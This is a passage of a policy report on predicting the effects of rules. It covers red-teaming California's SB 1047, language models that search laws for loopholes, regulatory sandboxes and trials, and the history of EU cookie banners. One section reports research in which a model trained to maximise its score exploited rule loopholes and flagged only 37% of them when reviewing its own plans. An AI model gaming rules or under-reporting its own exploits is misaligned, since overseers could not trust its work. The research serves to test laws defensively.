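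The prosecutor must also show a lack of reasonable care, and Chilson expects the outage itself to be the main evidence. The bill listed four considerations, including the quality of the developer's protocol and how it compared with those of similar developers. Whether harm occurred was not on the list, but the text did not bar a court from considering it. Psychological evidence supports Chilson's prediction more than the bill's wording does. In Kamin and Rachlinski's experiment, people who knew that a flood had happened were more than twice as likely to fault the city for not taking a precaution.

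Chilson overlooked a route that may be easier for a prosecutor. The penalty clause covered any violation that caused bodily harm or harm to property, without mentioning critical harm, and one of the duties was to carry out the safety protocol as written. A prosecutor who discovered that the developer had skipped a promised test could blame the patient's injury on the skipped test, without having to argue about "comparable severity". It would be hard to prove that skipping the test caused the injury. The penalty for a first violation could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or $10 million if that computing power cost $100 million, and the state could also seek damages.

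Chilson's strongest point is that an enforcer can gain without winning in court. Most FTC consumer protection cases end in settlements, and he expects developers to settle too, since they would already have handed over documents that an investigator could search for mistakes. The developers that SB 1047 covered could afford a trial more easily than most companies the FTC pursues, but even a weak case would have taken time and money to fight.

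### An official who wants to stop AI

In the second scenario, the leaders of the Government Operations Agency, which would have issued the detailed rules, want to slow AI development even though nothing has gone wrong. Earlier drafts made this easy because they required a developer to certify before training that its model was safe. An official could have claimed that a certificate counted only once the state had accepted it. The later text only required a developer to "transmit" a redacted copy of its protocol. Chilson says this weakens the claim but doesn't rule it out.

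The final wording gives the official less power than Chilson suggests. The copy went to the attorney general, so the agency had no filing to reject. A developer also had to submit a signed statement of compliance, but it was due within 30 days after first using or releasing the model commercially, which was too late to delay training. Some of Chilson's other suggestions are stronger than others.

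| The official's move | Relevant text | How well it works |
|---|---|---|
| Question the protocol and seek an injunction | The attorney general could sue over a violation and ask a court for an injunction | Possible, but a judge decides |
| Lower the threshold to catch more models | The agency could change the number of operations from 2027, but the $100 million cost minimum stayed in the statute | Limited |
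| Put abandoned requirements into the audit rules | These rules would be binding, but had to be consistent with federal guidance | Possible in part |
| Issue guidance that "reasonable care" forbids releasing a model openly | Guidance could contain "more specific" requirements, and developers had to consider it | The most promising |

The agency's regulations and guidance also needed approval from a nine-member board, with one seat for the open-source community and another for the AI industry. The appointment rules weakened this safeguard, because the governor chose five of the nine members, subject to confirmation by the state senate, and could dismiss those five at will. The official therefore needed a sympathetic governor and a compliant senate, which is much less likely than the agency having one zealous civil servant.

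### What supporters could answer

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, called it a "commonsense measure" and said it wrote into law commitments that large AI companies had already made, according to ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. That is a fair answer to complaints about the cost of compliance, but it does little to address Chilson's point about abuse, because turning voluntary commitments into law lets prosecutors enforce them.

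A better reply starts from Chilson's own view that ordinary liability law already constrains developers. That law also rests on reasonable care, and judges have long experience of limiting its reach. If it works as well as he believes, the same words in a statute should not be very dangerous. He could answer that SB 1047 would have given the state the developer's documents from the start, whereas an ordinary plaintiff must first present a plausible case. Supporters also thought waiting was risky. After the veto, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a co-sponsor, said in a statement published by the California State Senate that catastrophic threats from AI might materialise quickly.

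Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 for reasons unrelated to either scenario. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that it singled out models by size and cost instead of by risk. Chilson had also predicted compliance and audit costs in the tens of millions of dollars and delays of probably three to six months for new models, but he didn't show how he reached those figures. None of these forecasts can be checked because the bill never took effect, and the narrower law that California passed in 2025 doesn't test them either.

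### Weak points of the method

Opponents of a bill often do the red-teaming, because they have the strongest reason to spend days looking for faults. They are thorough, but have little reason to report the clauses that hold up or to offer repairs. Chilson, for example, suggested no new wording for "comparable severity", although repeating the $500 million minimum in the last item would have closed most of the gap. Friendlier critics include LawAI, a research institute that has commented on a federal AI bill. The bill's sponsors circulated it in 2026 as a discussion draft, a stage when changes are still easy to make. Readers can easily check a finding tied to a clause, so a red team's bias matters less when it reports that a loophole exists than when it judges how likely anyone is to use it.

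Red teams seldom estimate that likelihood. Chilson defends his less probable scenarios by saying that red teams normally consider edge cases. This is reasonable when a few words would fix the problem, but if closing a gap would weaken the rule, legislators need to know how much the gap matters. A red team could roughly estimate the probability of each step in its scenario. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the prosecutor sues after such an outage, and that the court would then have a 20% chance of accepting the argument on severity, then a 40% chance on causation, then a 50% chance on lack of care. The chance of a judgment against the developer is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 2%, while the chance of an expensive lawsuit is 25 times as high. Given these invented figures, a drafter should start with the power to investigate and sue, which matters more than the definition of harm.

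The last weakness is that lawmakers can ignore a red team's report without giving a reason, whereas an official impact assessment usually has to satisfy a reviewer. Kamin asked his colleagues to "drop everything", according to the Center for Public Integrity's *By all accounts, Trump's tax law is badly broken*, but the House and the Senate had both passed their versions by the time the report appeared. Negotiators released a merged bill on a Friday evening, with votes due the following week. The scholars spent the weekend on a second test and acknowledged in *The Games They Will Play Update* that they did not have time for a full analysis. Congress passed the bill within days.

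### What language models add

Expert time is the main cost of a desk exercise. Many American tax lawyers charge more than $1,000 an hour, and *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) needed at least nine hours of such a lawyer's time to reconstruct each of 36 known tax schemes. The paper then tested whether language models could do similar work by giving them the relevant law, the taxpayer's situation and the goal for each scheme, and asking for a strategy. A tax expert judged that 11 of the 36 strategies from OpenAI's o1-preview fully worked, as did 7 of the 36 from Anthropic's Claude 3.5.

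One of the working strategies appears to be new. Blair-Stanek and colleagues searched court decisions and official documents and found no earlier description of it. A taxpayer becomes the largest participant in a common trust fund, which pools investors' money. The fund then makes two opposite bets, so that one gains exactly what the other loses. It sells the losing bet first, and most of the tax loss goes to the taxpayer. The other participants then put in more money, which shrinks the taxpayer's share, so when the fund sells the winning bet later in the same tax year, most of the taxable gain goes to them.

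The models were worse at recognising schemes that fail. The researchers changed one step in each of the 36 schemes so that it could not work, then asked whether the result was at least legally arguable. An expert would have said no every time. OpenAI's o3 accepted 12 of the broken schemes, Google's Gemini 2.5 accepted 14 and Claude 4 accepted 20. When the models graded strategies that other models had written, their grades agreed only loosely with the expert's (rank correlations between 0.30 and 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement). A legislator's office that relied on these models alone would have received a long list of loopholes, including many that would not work.

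Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested a wider range of rules. They took 32 real rule systems, from airline tickets to drug patents, and removed the amendments that had closed known loopholes. They then trained a model to score as well as possible under the old rules, without telling it to look for loopholes. Whenever a plan exploited a gap, the system patched it, and the model had to find another way. The model's plans matched 61% of the real amendments on average, and 91% of the plans matched at least one. For airline tickets, one plan matched nine of the ten amendments. One of its tricks was to book a cheaper flight that connects in the traveller's actual destination and get off there.

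These results look better than the tax results partly because of how Liu and colleagues measured success. They counted a plan as a hit if a second model judged that it exploited a loophole regulators had once closed. The second model's judgments matched those of human reviewers in 93 of 100 cases, but it sometimes counted plans that merely complied with the rules. The loopholes were also public knowledge, so the tested model may have learned about them before the experiment. In 20 fictional worlds with planted loopholes, where memory should help less, it found 52% of them. Without the extra training, the same model found 61% of the planted loopholes and 54% of the real amendments, so most of the ability was present before that training.

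The patches often failed. In the drug patent and credit card simulations, many of them blocked the wording of a plan but not its underlying method, and later plans used the same method in more compliant language. This is a good reason to retest a text after every redraft. When asked to review its own plans, the model flagged only 37% of the loopholes it had found.

Some researchers want to leave the checking to formal logic. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) reports that GPT-4o found a known inconsistency in the American tax code with only one of three kinds of prompt. It proposes having the language model translate the statute into formal rules, then using a conventional logic program to look for contradictions. In *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, Fratrič, Holzenberger and Amariles (2025) built a prototype in which simulated taxpayers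 try out sequences of legal moves and unusually large profits point to a loophole. The main bottleneck was translating the law into formal rules, which even larger models did not do well enough. A logic program applies the rules it receives correctly, but it can't detect errors in their translation from the law.

Proposals for red teams that combine people and AI go further than the evidence. In the Stimson Center's *Hybrid AI and Human Red Teams*, the technology policy specialist David Bray calls for a standing team of this kind to examine every American technology policy before it takes effect. The AI would generate scenarios for how adversaries might respond, and the people would judge the diplomatic and practical issues. Citing past export controls, Bray argues that such a team could have predicted China's retaliation, but he reports no trial of the idea. The GDELT Project's *Legislative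 Experiments With Gemini* shows that a first attempt takes little effort. It used a single prompt to have Google's Gemini look for every way around a 2026 bill on sanctions against Russia and draft repairs. No expert graded the resulting list, so its quality is unknown.

Bray's division of labour fits the test results, since the models were better at proposing schemes than at rejecting bad ones. Liu and colleagues likewise want experts to verify any loophole before anyone acts on it. The models in these studies are now well behind the best available, and newer ones would probably find more loopholes. Researchers can easily test whether newer models also raise fewer false alarms by using Blair-Stanek and colleagues' method of closing a known loophole in a copy of the bill and checking whether the model still reports it. Governments have a reason to hurry, because companies and their advisers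 can run the same searches. Blair-Stanek and colleagues gave all 36 schemes to researchers at the American tax authority but published only five, partly to avoid helping people who want to pay less tax.

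## What can a sandbox or a trial reveal before a rule binds everyone?

Besides using red teams to predict how people will respond to a rule, officials can watch a few people or firms respond in a regulatory sandbox or a policy trial. A sandbox mainly shows whether a product works and is safe, while a trial shows what a new rule does by comparing people under it with people outside it. The two are easy to confuse because both are small and temporary.

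### How a sandbox runs

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms, opened the first regulatory sandbox in June 2016. According to the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017), an applicant must show that its product is new, would benefit consumers and is ready to be tested, and that it needs the sandbox to run the test. The FCA gives each accepted firm a case officer, who helps design the test.

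Most start-ups receive a restricted licence, which limits them to the number of transactions in their test plan. The FCA can also waive some of its own rules, advise a firm on how a rule applies to it, or promise in a letter not to take enforcement action. The FCA acknowledged in the founding report, *Regulatory sandbox*, that it could not change requirements that came from EU law.

Safeguards vary with the product. Firms that sent money abroad through digital currencies often had to guarantee full refunds if the money went missing, and qualified advisers checked the output of some automated advice services. Every firm needs a plan for closing its test early. When the test ends, the firm reports its results and leaves the sandbox, often with a full licence. Tests at first ran in six-month rounds, but firms have been able to apply at any time since August 2021 (McKee and Troullinou, 2022,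 *The Evolution of the FCA Sandbox*).

One firm used its test to send pounds to South Africa through a digital currency. Every transfer took less than an hour, and the firm's rates were 5% to 50% better than the best alternative. Such tests also showed the FCA how swings in a digital currency's value could cause trouble. But officials could learn little from them about whether the rules on money transfers were good, because nobody compared different rules.

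### Did the British sandbox help firms?

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) accepted 50 of the 146 firms that applied to the first two rounds of its sandbox, and 41 of those 50 tested. At least 40% of the firms that finished a test in the first round received investment during or after it. This doesn't show that the sandbox helped, because the FCA picked promising firms, which might have raised money anyway.

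*Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) compared firms that had already entered the FCA's sandbox with firms that would enter later, since both groups had passed the same selection. The FCA admitted 118 firms in five rounds between November 2016 and April 2019. Firms that had entered raised about 15% more capital over the following two years. A second comparison, with similar firms that never entered, gave almost the same result. Most of the effect came in the first two quarters after entry, when few firms could have had test results to show, so investors probably treated admission as a seal of approval. The published version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), also reports better survival and more patents among firms that entered.

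In *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022) studied the same five rounds and found no such gain. They matched 38 sandbox firms with 38 outsiders from the same industry and founding year. Sandbox firms were about 5 percentage points more likely than the outsiders to raise money in a given quarter, but no more likely to do so after entry than before. This suggests that the FCA selected stronger firms rather than strengthening them. However, the before-and-after comparison has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way, and sandbox firms raised money in only 17% of quarters, so the study could easily have missed a substantial benefit.

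Chatenay (2021) reports in *More than one-fifth of fintechs in the UK regulator's sandbox have collapsed* that 22% of the participants had gone out of business by April 2021. Many start-ups fail, and this count has no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether the sandbox helped them survive. Selection explains at least part of the participants' success, and nobody has cleanly separated the rest from the effect of the publicity that came with admission.

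### Did it change any rule?

What the regulator learned matters more here than whether firms prospered. The FCA expected the sandbox to get products to market faster, make finance easier to access, allow more products to be tested, and improve consumer safeguards. It did not list better rules as a benefit, and clear cases in which a test led it to change a rule are hard to find. The FCA's *Innovation Insights* describes Amplifi, a sandbox firm that uses AI to make financial documents clearer and contributed to a 2025 consultation on support for savers and investors. This shows that officials listened to the firm, but not that its test led them to change a rule.

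The FCA's group for stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value against a currency such as the pound, is better timed. Its firms test their products before Britain's new cryptoasset regime takes effect, and one stated purpose is to inform policy. If a test reveals a problem, officials may still be able to fix it before the whole market has to comply. But they will be learning from an unusual set of firms, since the FCA accepted only 13% of applicants to the sandbox in 2025.

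### Sandboxes for AI

The EU's AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox, originally by 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU published a law amending the Act, summarised in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). National authorities now have until 2 August 2027, according to the EU diplomatic service's *Artificial Intelligence*. The amendments also let the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for AI, open an EU-level sandbox with priority for smaller firms, according to the CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

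A firm testing a product in a sandbox under the EU's AI Act does not risk a fine under the Act if it follows the agreed test plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, though it remains liable for any damage. It can later use the exit report as evidence that it complies. These product tests come too late to shape the original text, which the EU adopted in 2024, but they can still influence guidance and later amendments.

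In November 2023, a Spanish decree let companies and public bodies test their AI systems against the coming requirements of the EU's AI Act. Spain chose twelve systems for the trial in 2025 and used the experience to write compliance guides. Ahern (2025), in *The New Anticipatory Governance Culture for Innovation*, expects other authorities to learn from Spain, but calls it "a tall order" to supervise safe tests while helping firms meet the Act's demands on fundamental rights.

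On 4 December 2026, EU governments agreed on common principles for sandboxes in all fields, including temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements (The Brussels Times, *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*, 2026). In *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, Divissenko (2026) sees the Commission's proposal for these principles as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. This would work only if authorities recorded which exemptions did no harm and legislators acted on those records.

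US states have set up AI sandboxes ahead of the federal government. A 2024 Utah law created an office that can temporarily relieve a company of state rules while it tests an AI product. One of the first agreements covered ElizaChat, a mental health app for teenagers. The office studied mental health chatbots at the same time, and in 2025 the legislature passed a law that restricts the sale of their users' data and requires the chatbots to disclose that they are not human. This is a rare case of a sandbox informing a rule, although the office's wider study probably mattered more than the single test. Texas lets firms test for up to 36 months under its own scheme. A federal bill that Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025 would let AI companies apply for two-year waivers of federal rules, renewable for up to ten years in total, which is closer to changing the law than testing it.

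### Trials of a rule

Some of the best examples of policy trials come from financial markets. In 2005 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, suspended its price restrictions on short selling, which is a way of betting that a share will fall. The suspension covered about a thousand shares, roughly every third one in a large index, and the SEC kept the restrictions for the others. The comparison showed little harm, and in 2007 the SEC abolished the restrictions. But the trial had taken place in calm markets, and in 2010, after the financial crisis, the SEC brought back a narrower restriction.

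Ahern describes a looser method, "pilot regulation", in which a government writes temporary rules and lets firms opt in. The EU has run such a pilot since March 2023 for trading in securities recorded on distributed ledgers, the kind of shared database that underlies cryptocurrencies. By mid-2025 authorities had approved only three operators, and that December the Commission proposed raising the pilot's size limits. The low take-up suggested that the limits were too tight, but it also left officials with little trading from which to judge the risks.

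### Six consent banners

*Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025) reports a trial directly relevant to a technology rule. In the trial, 563 American Chrome users installed an extension that replaced websites' consent banners with its own. Each time a participant reached a new website, the extension picked one of six banner designs at random. It passed the participant's choice on to the website where it could, so the choices had real consequences.

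Participants first visited 20 assigned websites, which let the researchers compare the designs on the same sites. They then browsed as they liked for a week. To limit disruption, the extension showed half of them a banner at most once every 10 minutes and the other half at most once every 60 minutes. This difference had no significant effect on their choices.

The baseline banner gave equal prominence to "accept all", "reject all" and settings. Participants could also close any banner without choosing. The table shows the results for the week of free browsing, with changes in percentage points.

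| Banner | Accept all | Reject all | Close without choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 61% | 14% | 22% |
| "Reject all" hidden behind settings | +5.4 | −9.4 | +1.9 |
| "Accept all" first, other buttons grey | +3.1 | −1.6 | −2.0 |
| "Accept all" first | +3.8 | −0.1 | −4.1 |
| "Reject all" first | +0.4 | +2.0 | −2.3 |
| "Accept all" hidden behind settings | −42.7 | +8.6 | +30.2 |

Chance could explain any change smaller than 2 points. Colour and order made little difference, but one extra click had a large effect. On the assigned websites, hiding the reject button had an even bigger effect, cutting rejections by 17.8 points, from 24% to about 6%. A regulator with these results would worry more about missing reject buttons than about bright colours.

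The results also show that a rule has to specify what happens when someone closes a cookie banner. About 52% of participants thought closing it rejected cookies, but American websites usually treat that as acceptance.

Participants spent 7.34 seconds on a baseline banner during free browsing and visited 53 websites a week on average. If every site had a banner, the time a user spent on them would be worth about $4 a week at the average American wage of $36 an hour (7.34 × 53 ÷ 3,600 × $36).

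That cost is the main reason Farronato and colleagues favour a single choice in the browser that applies to every website. No participant tried this option. The researchers estimated its value with a model based on participants' choices in the experiment, and assumed that a banner's annoyance is proportional to the time it takes. They estimated that a single browser-level choice would be worth $3.70 more per user per week than the best possible banner. Even a browser that rejected all cookies for everyone would be worth about $2 more than that banner.

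The dollar amounts depend heavily on the model, but the ranking depends on it less. A choice on each site would be as good as a browser setting only if people could deal with a banner in 0.64 seconds, less than a tenth of the time they actually took. Treating a closed banner as acceptance instead of rejection raises the average benefit by 7 cents a week, but costs the 18% of users who most dislike tracking about $1 each.

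### Could someone have run it earlier?

The EU made consent the general rule for cookies in 2009, and the GDPR tightened the standard for valid consent in 2018. By 2017 researchers had everything they needed for this experiment, including browser extensions, online recruitment services and plenty of websites with cookie notices. Before 2009 it would have been harder but still possible. Firefox already supported extensions, and Amazon had run a marketplace for small paid online tasks since 2005. But few websites had a banner where an extension could enter a user's choice, so the extension would have had to block the cookies itself.

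The study probably cost little compared with a law that affects most websites in Europe. Participants received $7.50 each, or about $4,200 in total, though the software and the researchers' time would have cost far more.

An early trial would probably have revealed how long a banner takes and, if someone had thought to test it, how strongly hiding a button affects choices. Farronato and colleagues took their designs from what companies were already doing, but a researcher in 2008 would have needed a red team to suggest them. The trial also could not have shown how many websites would put up a banner, which affects the total burden as much as the seconds spent on each one. Harrington and colleagues found that official cost forecasts often got quantities wrong too.

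The study also lasted only a week. The researchers' model suggests that by the third day participants already found closing a banner more attractive than rejecting cookies. People may behave differently again after years of banners.

### What a small trial misses

Trials and sandboxes often rely on volunteers. Of the 1,227 people who started the consent study, fewer than half produced usable data. People who will install software that records their browsing probably worry less about privacy than most, so the acceptance rates may be too high. In a later version of *Designing Consent*, Lin (2026) reports a follow-up survey in which separate American and European samples had similar attitudes to privacy. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since people who answer surveys are usually volunteers too.

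The small scale matters more, because no website had a reason to change its business for 563 people. If every browser offered a single choice and many users rejected tracking, publishers that lost advertising income might charge for access or press visitors to change the setting. The estimated gain of $3.70 doesn't account for such responses. Similarly, Google closed its Spanish news service over a national law, but it would hardly have done so over a trial with a handful of newspapers.

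Trials are also poor at revealing evasion. A firm that plans to break the rules is unlikely to apply to a sandbox, and one that gets in knows that a case officer is watching. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to run their full emissions controls only when they detected a test. Officials can partly make up for this by paying a red team to cheat during the trial, but they still won't know how many real firms would do the same.

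A trial treats similar people or firms differently, and some of them may sue. European courts allow such unequal treatment within limits. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice upheld an emissions trading scheme that covered steelmakers but at first left out makers of competing materials, partly because lawmakers were entitled to introduce a new and complex system step by step. France amended its constitution in 2003 to allow experimental laws with a limited purpose and duration.

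American regulators have less freedom to run trials. In 2020 a federal appeals court struck down an SEC trial that would have varied stock exchange fees across groups of shares. The judges held that the SEC could not impose costly requirements just to collect data, without first deciding that a rule was needed. This standard is awkward because regulators most want a trial when they don't yet know whether a rule is needed.

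### Phased starts and expiry dates

Lawmakers who can't run a trial can bring a rule into force in stages. The AI Act already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028, according to a timeline that the European Parliament updated in October 2026 (*AI Act*, 2025). Everyone covered by a stage has to comply, so officials can observe how the whole market reacts, including firms that wouldn't have volunteered for a trial.

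Officials can learn from a rule's early stages only if the later stages are similar and come long enough afterwards. The AI Act's first stage banned a few practices, and officials could learn little from those bans about the paperwork that high-risk systems would need. The EU's Digital Services Act, which governs how online platforms handle illegal content, applied to the largest platforms in August 2023 and to the rest in February 2024. Six months was too short to measure the effects and amend the law. A more useful design would start with a random selection of firms and add the others a year or two later. This would allow the kind of comparison that Cornelli and colleagues made, but without the FCA choosing the firms. The objection about unequal treatment would also be weaker, because all firms would end up under the same rule.

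EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) argues that the AI Act's openness to constant experimentation makes its rules less stable. Firms that expect a duty to be revised often may put off complying, and officials would then mistake the delay for a lasting effect of the rule.

A sunset clause makes a rule expire unless lawmakers renew it. Because the rule applies to everyone at once, it provides the most realistic evidence, but it also exposes everyone to any harm. By the expiry date, firms and agencies may have built their work around the rule. In 2001 the USA PATRIOT Act expanded government surveillance powers, and Congress set 16 of its provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 permanent. The government used one of the other two to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, until Congress ended the practice in 2015, when the provision was due to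 expire again. Congress had to vote because of the deadline, but the public knew about the programme only because Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, had leaked documents about it two years earlier.

A rule with an expiry date needs a plan for collecting evidence. Officials should start measuring before the rule applies, because a baseline is hard to reconstruct years later, when the vote on renewal is due.

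## Could the consent banners have been foreseen?

The duty to ask for consent comes from the ePrivacy Directive, although many people blame consent banners on the GDPR, a later law that mentions cookies only once. Since a 2009 amendment, the directive has required a website to get a visitor's consent before it stores or reads anything on their device, unless the service they asked for strictly needs it. Tomíšek explains in *Cookies and EU Law* that the directive borrows its definition of consent from general data protection law, so the GDPR's stricter definition has applied since 2018. From then on, a website could no longer treat continued browsing as agreement.

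The spread of banners fits this order of events. Martin Degeling and colleagues checked the most popular websites in every EU country and found cookie notices on 46% of them in January 2018, four months before the GDPR began to apply, and on 62% shortly after it did. A warning would have been most useful before the 2009 vote, when lawmakers could still change the duty, but national governments could have used one until the duty began to apply in 2011.

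### How the clause changed

The European Commission's original 2000 proposal had no rule on cookies. In 2001 the European Parliament voted to require "prior, explicit consent" before anyone stored information on a user's device. Advertisers and other businesses protested, and in January 2002 the Council replaced consent with a duty to inform users and let them refuse. This "right to refuse" became law later that year. Users could exercise it in their browser settings, and many websites did little more than mention those settings on a privacy page.

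The Commission proposed changes to the directive in 2007, probably because of a scandal that had little to do with websites. The record company Sony BMG had sold music CDs that secretly installed copy protection software on buyers' computers and left the computers easier to attack. The 2002 clause did not cover software installed from a disc. The Commission proposed extending the clause to such software while keeping users' right to refuse.

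Parliament added a consent requirement at its first reading in September 2008, along with the statement that "browser settings constitute prior consent". Under that version, setting a browser to accept cookies would have counted as consent, and few websites would have needed a banner. The Commission rejected the amendment in November. At its second reading in May 2009, Parliament restored the consent requirement but left out the words about browsers. The Commission and the Council then accepted the text "without specific justification", according to Tomíšek.

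Some governments seem to have believed that little had changed. Before the final vote, 13 member states declared that the clause did not alter the existing requirement, and that a right to refuse could still serve as consent. They relied on a recital, an introductory paragraph that explains a law but is not binding. The recital still referred to a right to refuse, and it allowed users to consent through browser settings where this was "technically possible and effective". In June 2010 the EU's data protection authorities jointly rejected the simplest version of this argument, saying that users did not consent merely because their browser accepted cookies by default.

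It is therefore hard to say what the lawmakers of 2009 foresaw. The 13 governments can hardly have expected banners on most websites, because they thought they were only rewording the old rule. The Commission's impact assessment was no help because it covered a proposal with no consent requirement, and nobody seems to have assessed Parliament's amendment. Parliament had seven months between its two votes, enough time for a short study. The same gap in assessment later appeared when the GDPR was being made.

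### What the British government knew

National governments had until 25 May 2011 to write the new rule into their own law. In September 2010 the British government published a consultation describing two ways to do this. Under a full opt-in, users would have to accept each cookie separately, through "repeated pop-up windows" or similar labels on every page that used cookies. Under the other option, browser makers would offer clearer settings and better information, and users would make their choices in the browser. The government preferred browser settings because they would avoid the "permanent disruption" of an opt-in.

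The government then paid the consultancy PwC to study the options. PwC's *Research into consumer understanding and management of internet cookies* (2011) combines an online survey of 1,012 internet users with case studies of 20 businesses. Only 13% of the users said they fully understood how cookies work, and even that figure may be too high. When PwC tested them with 16 statements about cookies, a majority knew the right answer to just one.

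PwC put the value of the time that users would spend on an opt-in at £170 million to £190 million a year. The full version of the study, by Lancefield, Ambler and colleagues (2011), in *Research into consumer understanding and management of internet cookies*, gives the calculation:

yearly cost = hours per cookie × cookies per year × value of an hour × number of users

The survey suggested that people would need 0.0063 hours, or about 23 seconds, to decide on a cookie. PwC assumed 200 cookies a year and valued an hour of free time at £3.68, a figure from transport planning. With 36.6 million regular internet users, the total comes to £170 million (0.0063 × 200 × £3.68 × 36.6 million). Including occasional users raises it to £189 million. The full version, published a month after the summary, converted these amounts to 2010 prices and reported £190 million to £235 million. The figure of 200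 cookies was an illustration not based on data, so the range is much narrower than the real uncertainty.

Users ranked the opt-in first. Two thirds said it would make them feel more secure, compared with 46% for browser settings, and only a third expected to find it too time-consuming. PwC doubted that they had fully considered the time it would take. That seems right, because respondents were judging a single pop-up in a questionnaire and had never had to deal with hundreds of them. A survey can measure whether people want control over their data, but it is a poor way to predict how they will feel about a chore they haven't tried.

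None of the businesses could estimate what compliance would cost them, because the wording was ambiguous, few companies had made plans, and much depended on what browser makers would do. The culture ministry (DCMS) therefore entered "Unknown" for the costs and benefits of both options in the cookies annex to *Implementing the revised EU Electronic Communications Framework* (2011). It also complained that the Commission's assessment contained no relevant numbers.

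The ministry could still count who would be affected. About 182,000 of the 239,000 British firms with ten or more employees had a website, and 40 million adults used the internet. The ministry wrote that an opt-in would "severely" hinder their internet use and that surfing would take significantly longer. Its assessment thus gave a fair description of the main side effect without any cost figures. Officials who cannot estimate the cost of an effect can at least say who will do what and how many people will be affected.

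The Information Commissioner, Christopher Graham, whose office enforces the rule in Britain, gave a similar warning as it came into force in May 2011. He said that "endless pop ups" would obviously ruin some users' browsing, and that he was not telling businesses to use them. He gave websites a year to comply. His office also put a banner with a tick box on its own website, and the number of visits recorded by its analytics software fell by about 90%, because most visitors ignored the box and the software could no longer count them. This gave companies that depended on tracking a reason to use banners that were harder to ignore.

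### Which forecasts came true

The British documents contain several other forecasts, including some bad ones.

| Forecast in 2011 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Pop-ups for each cookie | Websites usually ask once for all their cookies |
| About 23 seconds per decision | About 7 seconds per banner in the American trial of banner designs |
| Shoppers and readers move offline | The internet's share of British retail sales more than doubled by 2019 |
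| Half of digital advertising spending disappears (one agency) | Spending more than tripled between 2010 and 2018 |
| Companies switch to other tracking techniques | Some did, though browsers that block cookies gave them another reason to |

The forecasts about shopping and advertising depended on a strict opt-in, which Britain did not enforce. In 2012 the Commissioner's office accepted "implied consent", which let a website display a notice and assume that anyone who stayed had agreed. The office did the same on its own site in January 2013, so the forecasts were never properly tested. But the agency that supplied the figure had a lot to lose from the rule, and nothing since suggests that the figure was realistic.

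The forecast that companies would change technique deserves more credit. Lancefield and colleagues expected some companies to replace cookies with other technology if too many users refused consent, and one retailer spoke of an "innovation arms race" with regulators. A common substitute is fingerprinting, which recognises a device by details such as its screen size and software versions. A 2021 study by Umar Iqbal and colleagues found fingerprinting scripts on about a tenth of the 100,000 most popular websites. Tomíšek thinks the consent rule covers fingerprinting that queries the device, but probably not fingerprinting that uses only the information a browser sends anyway.

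In its summary of the opt-in's effects, PwC expected companies to ask for consent, lose business or track people in some other way. The summary leaves out the possibility that companies would ask in a way that made refusal difficult, which is the response that now annoys people most.

### What websites did

Many websites ignored the rule at first. Martino Trevisan and colleagues visited about 35,000 sites and reported in 2019 that 49% had set tracking cookies before the visitor consented. Others displayed a notice that offered no real choice. Such notices were no longer enough under the GDPR, and in October 2019 the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that a pre-ticked box did not count as consent.

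Websites then asked for consent more explicitly, but many made it easier to agree than to refuse. Midas Nouwens and colleagues examined 680 popular British sites that used the five most common consent tools. Only 11.8% met three minimum conditions: visitors had to agree actively, refusing was as easy as accepting, and no boxes were ticked in advance. In a small experiment by the same researchers, removing the reject button from the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points.

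Websites with a proper reject button do not always respect a refusal. Célestin Matte and colleagues tested 560 European sites in detail and found at least one suspected violation on 54% of them. A few sites recorded consent after a visitor had refused. In 2024 Ahmed Bouhoula and colleagues published automated tests of 97,000 sites and estimated that 65% of those with a reject option probably still collected data after a refusal. The two studies used different samples and definitions, so their percentages do not show whether compliance improved or worsened.

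Enforcement has changed some banner designs. In January 2022 the French data protection authority announced fines of €150 million for Google and €60 million for Facebook because users needed several clicks to refuse cookies but only one to accept them. A few months later Google began adding a "reject all" button to its European banners. The British ministry had called the extra cost of enforcement "negligible", which was accurate for years because officials did so little enforcement. A forecast of how firms will respond to a rule therefore needs an estimate of how strictly officials will enforce it.

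### How much time do the banners take?

The most widely quoted estimate is that Europeans spend 575 million hours a year on cookie banners. It comes from Legiscope, a company that sells software for GDPR compliance. In 2024, Legiscope assumed that 404 million people each visited 100 websites a month, that 85% of those sites had a banner, and that each banner took five seconds. That makes 1,020 banners and about 1.4 hours per person per year. Legiscope valued an hour at €25, which put the annual cost at more than €14 billion.

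Every important input was an assumption. The calculation counts 1,200 websites a year as if each showed a new banner, although people return to many of the same sites, which usually store their choice for some months. It leaves out people who use software to block banners. The €25 figure treats every second as lost working time, even when someone is looking up a recipe at home. Legiscope now says on its page that such totals need measured data, which is a good reason to stop quoting the old total as a finding.

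| Estimate | Seconds each | Number a year | Hours per person a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PwC, 2011 | 23 | 200 cookies | 1.3 |
| Legiscope, 2024 | 5 | 1,020 banners | 1.4 |
| American trial, if every site asked every week | 7.34 | about 2,760 banners | 5.6 |

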